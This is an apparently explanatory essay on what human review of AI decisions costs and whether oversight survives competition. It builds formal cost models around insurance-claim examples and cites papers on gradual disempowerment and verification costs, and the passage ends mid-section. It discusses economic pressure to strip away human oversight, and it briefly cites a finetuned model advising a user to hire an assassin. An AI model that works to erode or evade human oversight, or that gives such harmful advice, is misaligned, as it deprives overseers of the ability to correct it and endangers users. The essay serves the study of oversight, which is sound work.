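# What Human Oversight of AI Costs, and When It Survives Competition: Formal Models and Evidence

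## Why the shape of the cost of oversight matters

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person checks what an AI system decides or produces and has the power to correct or stop it. It is a common safeguard wherever firms and public bodies let software make decisions that their staff used to make. Oversight takes people's time, which costs money, and a firm that pays for it may have to compete with firms that do not. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of whether oversight can last under those conditions. The models reach conflicting conclusions, and much of the conflict comes from different assumptions about how the cost of checking changes as the number of decisions grows.

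An insurance claim is a simple case. In July 2025 the German insurer Allianz launched a system in Australia for claims on food spoiled when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven AI agents (programs that each do one job and pass on the result) that handle claims under AUD 500. One plans the work and another guards the data. Others check that the policy covers the loss, that there was a storm, and that nothing suggests fraud. Another works out the payout, and the last writes a summary for a claims handler, who decides whether to pay. In the company's example, a customer in Adelaide claims for AUD 250 of food and the file reaches the handler in under five minutes. Such claims used to take four days or more. "By design, payout decisions are never automated," says Maria Janssen of Allianz Services.

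The same company automates more of its German pet insurance claims. In 2025 it processed 49.7% of them fully automatically, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, and the system passes a claim to a person when it is uncertain. Both kinds of claim are mostly small and routine, but in Australia a person decides every payout, while in Germany about half are processed without human review.

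### Terms and symbols

*Delegation* is letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person would otherwise have made. The *AI cost per decision*, a, is the cost of having the AI produce one decision, before any review. The *review cost*, r, is the cost of having a person check one decision, which is mostly their time multiplied by their wage. The *cost share of oversight* is r / (a + r). Suppose a claims handler costs AUD 60 an hour and spends five minutes on a claim, and the software costs AUD 0.10 per claim. (Allianz does not publish these figures, and all the amounts here are invented.) Then r is AUD 5, a is AUD 0.10, and the cost share of oversight is 98%.

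The firm's benefit from its five dollars depends on four more quantities: the error rate p (how often the AI errs), the detection rate d (how often review catches an error), the loss L from one uncaught error, and the liability share λ (the fraction of that loss that falls on the firm). Considering only money, a check is worth paying for when r is smaller than λ × p × d × L.

The liability share is the hardest of these to estimate. When the system wrongly pays a claim, the insurer loses the whole sum, so λ is 1. When it wrongly refuses one, the customer loses the money, and the insurer is hurt only by complaints, fines or lost custom. In its food-spoilage system, Allianz escalates potential rejections to experienced handlers, although an insurer that considered only the claim money would check approvals instead. Presumably complaints and regulators matter more to Allianz than the AUD 250,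 so λ can't be inferred from the value of the claim.

Correcting errors also costs money. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes this in its formula for the cost of a delegated task. In the symbols used here, the formula is a + r + p × d × h, where a is the cost of running the AI, r the cost of the check, p the AI's error rate, d the share of errors caught, and h the cost of doing the task by hand. If the AI errs on 5% of claims, the handler catches 80% of the errors and a claim costs AUD 20 to settle by hand, redoing the caught claims adds an average of 80 cents per claim. Good review is therefore slightly more expensive than careless review, even when both take the same number of minutes, because more claims have to be redone.

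### Four shapes of cost

Economists call a cost fixed when it stays the same however much a firm produces. A review cost that is "fixed per decision" is a variable cost in their terms, because the firm pays the same amount for each claim and the total rises in proportion to the number of claims. A cost fixed *per system* is fixed in the economist's sense, because the firm pays it once, whether the system decides a thousand claims or a million.

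The table compares these two with the other shapes in the literature. It leaves out errors and their correction, and n is the number of decisions.

| Shape of the review cost | Total cost | 1,000 claims (AUD) | 100,000 claims (AUD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | a × n | 100 | 10,000 |
| Per decision | (a + r) × n | 5,100 | 510,000 |
| Proportional to output | (a + k × v) × n | 5,100 | 510,000 |
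| Falling with AI help | (a + b + (1 − s) × r) × n | 2,200 | 220,000 |
| Per system | F + a × n | 100,100 | 110,000 |

In the row for a cost proportional to output, v is the average size or value of a piece of work and k is the cost of checking one unit of it. If claims average AUD 250 and a check costs two cents per dollar claimed, the total equals that in the per-decision row. The totals differ once the average piece of work gets larger. If an AI tool drafts sixty-page contracts where lawyers used to write twenty pages, reviewers have three times as much to read for the same number of contracts.

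In the row for a cost that falls with AI help, a second AI system screens or summarises the work first. It costs b per item (here ten cents) and saves the reviewer a share s of the time (here 60%). The help saves money whenever b is less than s × r. As long as any human time remains, the total still rises linearly with n, but less steeply. The formula does not account for whether a reviewer who reads a summary catches as many errors as one who reads the file.

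The per-system cost F, here AUD 100,000, covers work such as testing the system before launch and monitoring its results afterwards. Spread over 1,000 claims, it comes to AUD 100 a claim, far more than the AUD 5 cost of checking each one. The two costs are equal at 20,000 claims, and at 100,000 claims F comes to AUD 1 a claim. Some of Allianz's oversight costs are of this kind. The company registers each use of AI, assesses its risks from design to shutdown, and compares the system's output with actual claim outcomes on management dashboards. Outsiders can also check at the level of the system. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*, insurance regulators are piloting a tool across 12 US states to assess how insurers use AI. Treating F as a one-time cost is a simplification, since a firm that replaces its model every few months pays some of F again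 each time.

Firms can also have people check only a share m of the decisions, which makes the total cost (a + m × r) × n. This reduces the number of reviews but not the cost of each one.

### The argument that oversight gets priced out

Much of the interest in these formulas comes from an informal argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought, and so have to keep people fed, educated and more or less willing. AI threatens this dependence by offering more competitive alternatives to people in almost every role. Decision-makers then face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist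 eventually lose their place to those who do not. Without human participation, the systems drift away from what people want, perhaps irreversibly. The argument does not assume a sudden takeover or malicious machines.

In their one sentence on oversight by firms, Kulveit and colleagues write that companies that keep strict human oversight would likely be "at a significant competitive disadvantage", and perhaps unable to compete at all. They give no cost function, but their prediction depends on one. If r stays at five dollars while a falls towards nothing, a firm that checks every claim pays the same extra cost per claim however large it grows. If checking instead costs a fixed F per system, the firm's disadvantage against a rival that doesn't check is one dollar a claim at 100,000 claims, and it shrinks as the firm grows. The prediction is plausible in the first case and rather doubtful in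 the second.

Some of their other remarks can be read as claims about r. They expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, so a check adds delay as well as expense. A delay of a few hours is acceptable for a food-spoilage claim but not for a trade in a fast market. They point out that human labour is subject to payroll taxes and workplace rules that don't apply to AI, which raises r relative to a. They also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which would make competent reviewers scarcer. Their separate claim that AI will come to make better decisions than people concerns the value of review, because a handler who overturns correct decisions does harm even if unpaid.

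AI can replace the people who do the work without removing the people who check it. Project Nemo, the food-spoilage system, automates nearly every step of a claim but keeps the handler at the end. So figures on jobs lost to AI do not show that oversight is disappearing. Even if oversight survived, that would not fully answer Kulveit and colleagues. Part of their argument is about wages, which have made up about 60% of US output for a century and give most people their power as consumers. A small group of well-paid reviewers would not make up for the loss of those wages.

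Other writers state the cost assumption more openly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains the replacement of human managers by saying that keeping them "courts immediate economic disadvantage". *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck rationally remove it. A bottleneck is a cost that grows with throughput, so this argument does not apply to a per-system check.

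*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds this assumption into its formulas. The cost of automating a task is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge. The cost of verifying it is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the true outcome to emerge, divided by the expert's experience. Because computing power appears only in the first formula, growth in computing drives the cost of automating towards zero but leaves the cost of verifying unchanged, so the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check widens. This result follows from the choice of formulas, which are assumed, not estimated. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that tools that let experts see at a glance where a system has gone wrong would lower the cost of verifying, and they urge firms to invest in them.

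The falling cost of AI is also an assumption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a premise they share, sometimes without stating it.

### The firm, the AI and the reviewer

Economists model delegation as a relationship between a *principal*, who hands over a task, and an *agent*, who carries it out. An agent here is anyone who acts for another, not only an AI agent. *Moral hazard* arises when the principal cannot see how much effort the agent makes, and so may get less than it paid for. A firm that pays a person to check an AI system is a principal in two relationships, since it relies on the AI to decide and on the reviewer to check.

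A firm using an AI system has trouble specifying what it wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, liken the reward used to train an AI system to an incomplete contract. Nobody can write down everything they want in advance, so the system may end up pursuing something else. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a language model to write code with security holes, and the model also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. They warn against simply relabelling the human agents in existing economic models as AI. For example, an insurer cannot dock a program's pay, but it can retrain, restrict or replace the program, and each of these is work on the whole system. The same goes for instructions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts a manager, who can ask a subordinate whether they see why something matters, with a firm using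 an AI agent, which has to set out its reasons beforehand in a form that the system can track and the firm can later inspect. Much of the cost of the relationship between the firm and the AI is therefore per system.

A firm and its reviewer can want different amounts of effort put into checking. Huang and colleagues model a worker who may hand a task to an AI and then chooses how hard to check the result. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. The worker does all the checking but bears only part of the consequences, so a perfectly rational worker will often check less than the institution would like. In their illustrative values, success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, while each unit of effort reduces the worker's payoff by 1 and the institution's by 0.3. These values imply that catching every AI error would be worth between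 1.9 and 3.7 units per delegated task to the worker (depending on how easily the worker can redo it) and between 6.3 and 6.8 to the institution, before subtracting the effort of checking. Because the values are made up, they show that the institution gains more from checking, but not how much more. In the model, a tiny difference in skill at checking can also move a worker abruptly from checking delegated work to delegating with no check at all, and this result does not depend on the illustrative values.

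So r buys the firm a reviewer's time but does not guarantee any particular d, and detection can fall to zero while the payroll stays constant. The two relations also make each other harder to monitor. A handler who approves 99 claims in 100 may be reading carefully and finding the AI sound, or may have stopped reading. The firm cannot easily tell which, because it hired the handler to catch AI errors it could not see itself. To find out, it has to pay someone to recheck a sample or wait for complaints.

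### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Formal models show what follows if the cost takes a given shape, but not which shape it takes in radiology or claims handling. Cost measurements can help there, since multiplying reviewers' time by their wage gives r, though not d. Experiments do give d, because the researchers plant the errors and know how many there are, but the participants know they are in a study and often see far more errors than a working reviewer would. Market studies compare prices, entry and concentration before and after firms had to bear some new cost. They come closest to observing competition directly, but it is hard to separate the cost of oversight from everything else that changed in the same years. Deployment records show what firms do, but usually in the firms' own words, which need careful reading. For example, Allianz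 says in one account of its food-spoilage system that a person is behind every payout decision, while another account mentions that potential rejections are escalated but doesn't say how closely anyone looks at the approvals.

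## What a fixed review cost per decision implies as AI gets cheaper

Suppose a firm uses AI for many similar decisions and pays a person to check each one. The check takes the same few minutes whichever model made the decision, so the review cost per decision, r, stays the same while the AI cost per decision, a, falls. Review therefore makes up a growing share of the firm's cost per decision. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that strict oversight will put firms at a disadvantage is most plausible in this case.

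A decision costs the firm a without review and a + r with it, where r is the fixed cost of the review. If r is $2 and a is $1, a reviewed decision costs $3, and oversight's share of that cost, r / (a + r), is 67%. The share rises to 95% when a falls to ten cents and to 99.5% when a falls to one cent. As a approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, however small r is. For example, a five-cent review makes up 99.5% of the cost when a is 0.025 cents.

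Review therefore sets a minimum cost per decision. When a falls from $1 to one cent, an unreviewed decision becomes 99% cheaper, but a reviewed one becomes only 33% cheaper, at $2.01. The firm's costs then depend almost entirely on reviewers' pay. A 10% wage rise adds 6.7% to the cost of a reviewed decision when a is $1, and nearly 10% when a is one cent. The reviewed decision also goes from three times the cost of the unreviewed one to 201 times, although the difference remains $2.

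### How fast AI gets cheaper

AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median posted price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. That comparison mixes models of very different quality. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracked the price per token of reaching a given score on six benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch was less sure they would last.

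These figures track the price of the cheapest model that is good enough. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead estimates the price of a given level of capability across all the text and code models on sale. It finds a much slower fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), with no fall in the last seven months. The prices of individual models changed by only about 7% a year. The decline came from new models that were more capable than the old ones and cost about the same, so a firm that keeps the same model saves little.

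Firms pay for finished tasks, however, so cheaper tokens don't save them money if the model uses many more of them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied token prices by the number of tokens models used on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Reaching a fixed score became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, although the programming tests covered too few models to rule out no change. Over the same period, running the best available model became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Both can be true because a tenfold fall in price does not offset a hundredfold rise in the computation needed for a slightly better score. Epoch AI points out that harder tasks often take more steps.

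Other estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper per task disagree. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) put the annual fall at thirteenfold. Zhu could not establish any fall per completed task, and withdrew a result that had claimed one in an earlier version of Zhu's paper. This doesn't refute Epoch's figure, because Zhu's token counts all come from the summer of 2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch found to be the cheapest at their level.

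Costs per token and per task fall at different rates, so the choice of measure affects the cost share considerably. A firm that settles the same kind of small claim every year needs a fixed level of performance, so Gundlach and colleagues' figure for a fixed score is probably the closest guide. If the AI cost per decision, a, starts at $1 and falls tenfold a year, the cost share of a $2 check rises from 67% to 99.5% in two years. The same rise takes nine years at Zhu's rate of 40% a year, and about 66 years at 7%, the rate for a firm that never changes its model. These figures only extrapolate each rate, and Zhu warns against using a rate from such a short period as a forecast.

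### When a check pays for itself

A cost share of 99.5% looks like a good reason to stop reviewing. But a firm that counts its losses has to compare the whole expected cost of a decision with and without review. Without review the cost is a + λ × p × L, the AI's cost plus the firm's share of the expected loss from errors. With review it is a + r + λ × p × (1 − d) × L, since the reviewer misses a fraction 1 − d of the errors. When we subtract one from the other, a cancels out, and review pays under the condition given earlier:

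λ × p × d × L > r.

If an uncaught error costs $100, a reviewer catches 80% of errors, and the firm bears the whole loss (λ = 1), review saves the firm an average of $80 per AI error. At $2 a check, review pays for itself when the AI errs on more than 2 / 80, or 2.5%, of decisions. The table gives the expected cost per decision for an AI with an error rate above 2.5% and for one with a rate below it.

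| AI cost a | Cost share of oversight | 5% errors, no review | 5% errors, review | 1% errors, no review | 1% errors, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 67% | $6.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 | $3.20 |
| $0.10 | 95% | $5.10 | $3.10 | $1.10 | $2.30 |
| $0.01 | 99.5% | $5.01 | $3.01 | $1.01 | $2.21 |

In every row, review saves $2 per decision at a 5% error rate and loses $1.20 per decision at 1%. The cost share therefore doesn't indicate whether review is worth paying for.

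Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that the best models complete tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this percentage has not risen even though the tasks have become longer and the computing bills larger. If a person would charge $10 for a task, the AI costs 30 cents, and a $2 check is already 87% of the total. But the estimate is for tasks so long that the models succeed only half the time, so a firm that dropped the check to save that 87% would be accepting a 50% error rate.

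Other changes can make review unprofitable by raising the break-even error rate. The rate doubles to 5% if the firm bears only half the loss, or if the reviewer catches only 40% of errors. If the reviewer's wage rises by half, so that a check costs $3, the rate rises to 3.75%. If the firm redoes each caught error by hand for $10, the check saves $72 per error instead of $80, and the rate rises to 2.8%.

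Technical progress is most likely to make review unprofitable by lowering the AI's error rate, p. Zhu's results suggest that this may already matter more than price. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, while their measured capability rose a great deal. A firm that buys a typical new model each year would therefore see p fall while a hardly changes. How far p would fall is unclear, because benchmark scores don't measure error rates on insurance claims.

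The AI's cost per decision, a, does affect whether the firm delegates at all. Suppose a person can do the task without errors for $6. With a 5% error rate, a reviewed AI decision costs a + $3 in expectation, so the firm keeps the person until a drops below $3 and then switches to AI with review. Cheaper AI then creates new reviewing work. With a 1% error rate, the firm switches directly from the person to unreviewed AI once a drops below $5. The model of Huang and colleagues has abrupt switches of the same kind.

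Catalini and colleagues separate the two choices in a similar way. In their model, a firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a worker's wage, and it can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than a budget B, the most it would pay for safety on that task. Cheaper computing therefore leads firms to automate more tasks, including some that cost too much to verify, but it doesn't make verification less worthwhile on tasks they already automate. An insurer could keep reviewing every food-spoilage claim and still leave a growing share of its decisions unreviewed, because it had started to automate other decisions without reviewing them.

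### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described a similar pattern in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet still takes four musicians about as long as it did when the piece was new, while a factory worker produces far more per hour than before. Factory wages rise with output per hour, and concert halls have to raise their pay too or lose their musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, even though the musicians are no less efficient. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease and apply it to teaching, nursing and other services that consist mostly of someone's time.

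Review consists mostly of someone's time, so it becomes more expensive relative to AI output. Whether it also becomes more expensive in dollars depends on wages. In Baumol's mechanism, reviewers' wages rise because they could earn more elsewhere as other industries become more productive. If their wages rise 2% a year faster than prices, a $2 check costs $2.97 after twenty years, and the break-even error rate rises from 2.5% to 3.7%. But if AI takes over the jobs that reviewers could move to, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, their wages may stagnate or fall, and so may r. Review would still become more expensive relative to a, but only r enters the break-even rule. The argument also assumes that a check keeps taking the same amount of time, which changes if reviewers have AI tools.

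Baumol did not think that the costly services must disappear. An economy that produces everything else more cheaply can afford as many concerts as before, and a firm whose reviewed decisions cost $2.01 instead of $3 can now afford review more easily. But people enjoy concerts for their own sake, while a firm that considers only money wants review for the losses it prevents. Such a firm may well lose interest in review as its AI improves and there are fewer losses to prevent.

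Catalini and colleagues describe a variant that affects experts, "verification cost disease". Experienced reviewers work faster, but they are scarce and charge more. An expert who needs half the time and earns two and a half times as much makes the check 25% more expensive. Their formula also includes the wait for the true outcome, because the reviewer stays responsible for a mistake until then. That wait ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. Their cost of verification can therefore be very high even when the reviewer spends only an hour on the case, unlike r, which counts only working time.

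### When unreviewed errors spread

The break-even rule assumes that each error does its damage separately, so doubling the number of unreviewed decisions doubles the losses. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an AI purchasing agent relies on a bad supplier page and places forty orders before anyone looks, whereas a clerk who misread the same page would have placed one.

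They use a for the share of actions that the AI takes without review. Since a already stands for the AI's cost, call this share u. The expected cost per action is then

T(u) = c × (1 − u) + h × u × (1 + βu).

Here c is the cost of reviewing one action, the same as r above, and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, not the cost of doing a task by hand. β measures how strongly errors spread. If β is 1.5, the harm per unreviewed action rises from h when almost everything is reviewed to 2.5 × h when nothing is.

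The slope of the cost is T′(u) = −c + h + 2βhu. If β is zero, the slope is constant, so the firm minimizes cost by reviewing everything if h is greater than c and nothing if h is smaller. This is the break-even rule with h in place of λ × p × d × L. If β is positive, the slope increases with u, and the cost is lowest where the slope is zero, at u = (c − h) / (2βh), as long as this share lies between 0 and 1.

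| Harm per unreviewed action | Share left unreviewed | Range if c = $2 and β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ c | None | $2 or more |
| Between c / (1 + 2β) and c | (c − h) / (2βh) | $0.50 to $2 |
| h ≤ c / (1 + 2β) | All | $0.50 or less |

With c = $2, h = $1 and β = 1.5, the firm minimizes its cost by leaving one third of its actions unreviewed. It then pays $1.83 per action, compared with $2 if it reviews everything and $2.50 if it reviews nothing. In the earlier example, with a $100 loss and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, a harm of $1 corresponds to an error rate of 1.25%. Under the break-even rule, the firm would stop reviewing at that rate, but if errors spread, it still reviews two thirds of its actions. It stops altogether only when the error rate falls to about 0.6%. Adding the AI's own cost to T(u) raises the total by the same amount at every u, so the cheapest share to leave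 unreviewed doesn't change.

Full autonomy pays when the expected harm is small enough relative to the cost of review. With β = 1.5, the firm should review nothing once a check costs four times the expected harm, as in the last row of the table. Darapaneni and colleagues overlook this case in their book, writing that when harm is below the cost of review, some autonomy pays but full autonomy does not. They also make a small error in one example, where they leave 78% of actions unreviewed for harm at "a third" of review cost. Their formula gives 67% for that ratio, and 78% for a ratio of 0.3.

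They also add two constraints, and cheaper AI can affect the second. The first is that the law may require a person to review some actions whatever the cost, and they cite the EU's data protection rules on decisions with legal effects for individuals. In the worked case, a requirement to review everything adds 17 cents to the firm's cost per action. The second is the number of reviewers. If cheaper AI leads the firm to double its actions without hiring anyone, its staff can check only one third of them instead of two thirds, and the cost per action rises from $1.83 to $2. The next $2 check would then prevent $3 of harm, so a firm that counts its losses has good reason to hire if it can find competent reviewers. The share of actions reviewed could therefore fall as AI gets cheaper, even though more review would be worth paying for.

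For the total budget, Darapaneni and colleagues borrow a result from information security research. Gordon and Loeb (2002) showed that, under fairly broad assumptions, a firm should spend no more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it. In the earlier example with a 5% error rate, the expected loss is $5 a decision, so the limit is $1.84. This rules out the $2 check, even though the check prevents $4 of losses. The conflict comes from the assumption that a firm can spend a little at a time and that each further dollar prevents less than the one before. The limit is therefore a doubtful guide to this kind of review, where a firm can only buy a whole check or none.

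Darapaneni and colleagues present T(u) as a conceptual model and say that nobody has estimated its parameters. In one of their exercises, readers log an AI agent's actions for a week, note which ones someone reviewed and which caused harm, and work out h, β and the best share to leave unreviewed. A week is unlikely to be enough for a fairly reliable agent. At an error rate of 1.25%, 400 actions would contain about five errors, which might be enough to estimate h roughly but not to learn much about how errors spread.

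## Models in which review cost grows with output or falls with AI help

In the previous section, oversight's share of the cost climbed towards 100% because the review cost r stayed fixed while the AI's cost a fell. But longer work takes longer to check, and software can shorten the reading. Other models therefore let r vary with a, grow with the length of the work, or fall as AI takes over part of the checking.

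### Review as a constant multiple of the AI's cost

Suppose that every dollar a firm spends on AI work requires τ dollars of review. If the AI work for a decision costs a, the decision costs a(1 + τ) with review, and oversight's share of that cost is τ / (1 + τ), whatever the value of a. If τ is 2, the share is 67% whether a is $1 or one cent, and reviewed work costs three times as much as unreviewed work.

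But the difference in dollars shrinks from $2 to two cents. A customer with one claim won't notice two cents, but an insurer that pays a contractor to process millions of claims might switch to one that charges a third as much. Cheaper review is also easier to justify by the losses it prevents. In the earlier example with a $100 loss, a $2 check pays for itself when the error rate is above 2.5%, and a two-cent check does so above 0.025%.

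A constant τ is plausible when the same thing drives both costs. If an AI company charges by the page and the reviewer reads at a steady speed, a contract three times as long triples both a and r. This holds across contracts of different lengths in the same year, but not necessarily from one year to the next. If the price per page halves while the reviewer reads no faster, τ doubles, and the share rises just as it does when r is fixed. τ stays constant over the years only if checking gets cheaper as fast as producing does, which in practice means computers do most of the checking.

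As long as people do the reviewing, the time it takes grows with output. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each decision gets through 96 in an eight-hour day, so a firm whose AI makes 10,000 decisions a day needs about 104 reviewers, and twice as many if the AI makes 20,000. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) compares the rate at which decisions need approval with the rate at which people can understand them well enough to approve them. A firm can raise the first by running more agents in parallel, but the second grows at best in proportion to staff. Once more decisions need approval than people can understand, the firm has to hire, let work wait or approve it unread. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same observation about software teams, whose capacity for review does not grow when their agents write more code.

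Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a reason why human effort might stay proportional to the size of the work however good the AI becomes. Liang divides a task into E small decisions. A share ν of them is novel, which means that the AI cannot infer what the person wants and has to be told. The person also verifies the output, corrects errors and breaks the task into pieces, and each of these activities takes a roughly constant effort per decision. Total effort is then

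H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where the three c's stand for verification, correction and breaking up the task. A better AI lowers these coefficients, but a task twice as long still takes twice the effort. Liang compares this with Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits the gain from adding processors. If people must still do a tenth of the work, AI can raise output per person at most tenfold.

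The conclusion is very close to the assumption, and Liang calls the sum "essentially bookkeeping". Simulations of four kinds of agent all show effort growing in proportion to E, but the program adds a fixed amount of verification effort for every decision, which nearly guarantees that result. In the simulation with 30% novel decisions, each decision takes 0.84 units of effort, made up of 0.30 for instructing the AI, 0.49 for correcting its errors and only 0.05 for verification. These figures follow from values that Liang chose, so they don't show that verification takes little effort in practice. Liang also notes an important exception, which is that verification effort may not grow with the length of the output at all where a machine can check the result, as with a test suite for code or a formal proof.

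### Longer tasks

AI agents increasingly hand over hours or days of work at once. To see what this does to the cost share, let v be the length of the work, q the AI's price per unit of length, and r = k × v^γ the cost of checking it. The cost share is then

k × v^(γ − 1) / (q + k × v^(γ − 1)).

The cost share is the same at every task length if γ is 1, rises with length if γ is above 1, and falls with length if γ is below 1. A test suite that runs overnight without a person pushes γ below 1. Work in which a late page can contradict an early one pushes it above 1, because the reviewer has to keep going back. If someone checks a growing draft every five pages and rereads it from the start each time, a 20-page draft takes 50 pages of reading and a 60-page draft takes 390, nearly eight times as much for three times the length. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) uses a cost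 of this kind. Its experiments have an AI build a web page or write part of a research paper in ten stages, with three stages of oversight, and measure the cost of review by the length of the draft. Early checks have a lower measured cost, but the reviewer has seen less of the work.

*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes a case in which reviewing an argument took longer than producing it with AI. Researchers used GPT-5.4 Pro to construct a counterexample concerning AdaBoost, a machine-learning algorithm. The review took longer mainly because the models' explanations had gaps and ambiguities. Asking the models to criticise the solution had already removed some false claims, but not all. This is a single case with an unusually intricate argument, and clearer AI explanations would presumably take less time to check.

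The number of checks also depends on how reliable each step is. In Liang's version, a person checks the work before the chance that every step since the last check was right falls below a target R. If each step is right with probability z, the interval between checks is log R / log z steps. For a target of 80%, that is 22 steps when z is 99% and 223 steps when z is 99.9%. The number of checks in a 1,000-step task therefore falls from about 45 to four or five. In this formula, each additional nine of reliability makes checks about ten times rarer, although Liang writes that they become rarer only logarithmically as agents improve. The number of checks per task stays the same only if tasks grow tenfold for every nine. Fewer checks save little time, however, if the reviewer has to read everything the agent did since the last one.

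Accuracy alone does not predict how much review an AI needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. The paper also cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Firms can thus limit the cost of long tasks by not delegating them whole.

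Some long tasks may be hard to delegate in full anyway. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) covers 18,796 tasks from a US database of occupations and finds that full delegation is most likely for tasks that take a person about twelve minutes. Longer tasks tend to include a judgement, some coordination or a sign-off, and one such step is enough to keep a person involved. But both the task times and the scope for delegation are AI models' estimates, not measurements.

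### The race between the two costs

If AI tools shorten the check, r falls along with a. Suppose a falls at a steady rate α and r at a steady rate ρ, so that a(t) = a₀ × e^(−αt) and r(t) = r₀ × e^(−ρt). Then

r(t) / a(t) = (r₀ / a₀) × e^((α − ρ)t).

Oversight's share of the cost increases with this ratio, so it grows if r falls more slowly than a, stays the same if they fall equally fast, and shrinks if r falls faster. If r falls more slowly, a check that starts out cheap only delays the growth.

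Part of a check may resist every tool, since a person who is to take responsibility for a decision has to spend at least some time on it. Review cost then has two parts,

r(t) = r_min + x(t),

where r_min is the human minimum and x(t) is the compressible part, which AI help can shrink towards zero. As long as r_min is above zero and a keeps falling towards zero, the share approaches 100% in the end, even if x falls much faster than a. The table starts from a = $1 and r = $2 and lets a halve every year.

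| Year | AI cost a | Share if all of r halves yearly | Share if $0.50 is fixed and the rest halves | Share if $0.50 is fixed and the rest falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | $0.50 | 67% | 71% | 57% |
| 2 | $0.25 | 67% | 78% | 67% |
| 3 | $0.125 | 67% | 85% | 80% |
| 5 | $0.031 | 67% | 95% | 94% |
| 10 | $0.001 | 67% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With very fast AI help, the share falls in the first year but returns to its starting level after two years. A firm that looked only at the first year would conclude that AI help was permanently reducing the burden of oversight.

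A high share doesn't by itself make a check unprofitable. In the column where $0.50 is fixed and the rest halves, r falls to $0.55 after five years, so the break-even error rate in the same example drops from 2.5% to 0.7%. Suppose the AI's error rate p starts at 5% and also halves every year. If a check always costs $2, review breaks even at one year and loses money after that. With the $0.50 minimum, review is still profitable at two years but not at three. If all of r halves every year, p stays at twice the break-even rate and review remains profitable indefinitely. The human minimum matters because the losses that review prevents eventually fall below it.

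These figures are based on the assumption that a shorter check catches as many errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) provides some support for this. In that study, an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, with no meaningful effect on accuracy, though it also made them more confident. How much of r can be compressed probably depends on how deep the check goes. Huang and colleagues assume that easy errors are found first and that deeper checks require costlier work, such as recomputing a result or consulting an expert. An AI tool can recompute a result for pennies, but a consultation still takes the expert's time.

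Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, assumes that review has no human minimum. The paper defines the leverage of a delegated task as

human hours saved / (planning time + time spent on interruptions + review time).

In Loosmore's model, interruptions and review both fall to zero as the agent and its user build up shared memory. Planning does not fall to zero, because every new task contains something that no memory could have covered. Review disappears because automated checks and other agents take it over, but the paper offers no data for this. It also assumes that the task succeeds, and lists failure among the open problems. Since people review work in case it has failed, the formula leaves out the main reason for review.

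Loosmore's planning time nevertheless affects the cost share. A firm has to tell the AI what it wants whether or not it reviews the result, so planning belongs with a. If instructions and checks each have a minimum cost of $0.50 per task, the share approaches 50% instead of 100%. When the same task recurs thousands of times, one set of instructions, occasionally updated, covers every repetition, and its cost per task becomes negligible. The share is therefore more likely to approach 100% for insurance claims than for one-off projects.

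Some of the apparent savings may also be costs that have moved elsewhere. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), reducing supervision shifts the checking work to before and after the agent acts. Someone has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, and someone has to validate the result afterwards, repair any damage and keep evidence in case of a dispute. Setting the agent's limits is mostly a cost per system, but the costs of repairs and disputes grow with the number of decisions. A firm that measures only reviewers' time would miss both kinds of cost.

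### The model of Catalini, Hui and Wu

The formulas so far deal with one kind of decision. Catalini and colleagues model a whole economy of tasks, each with its own cost to automate and cost to verify:

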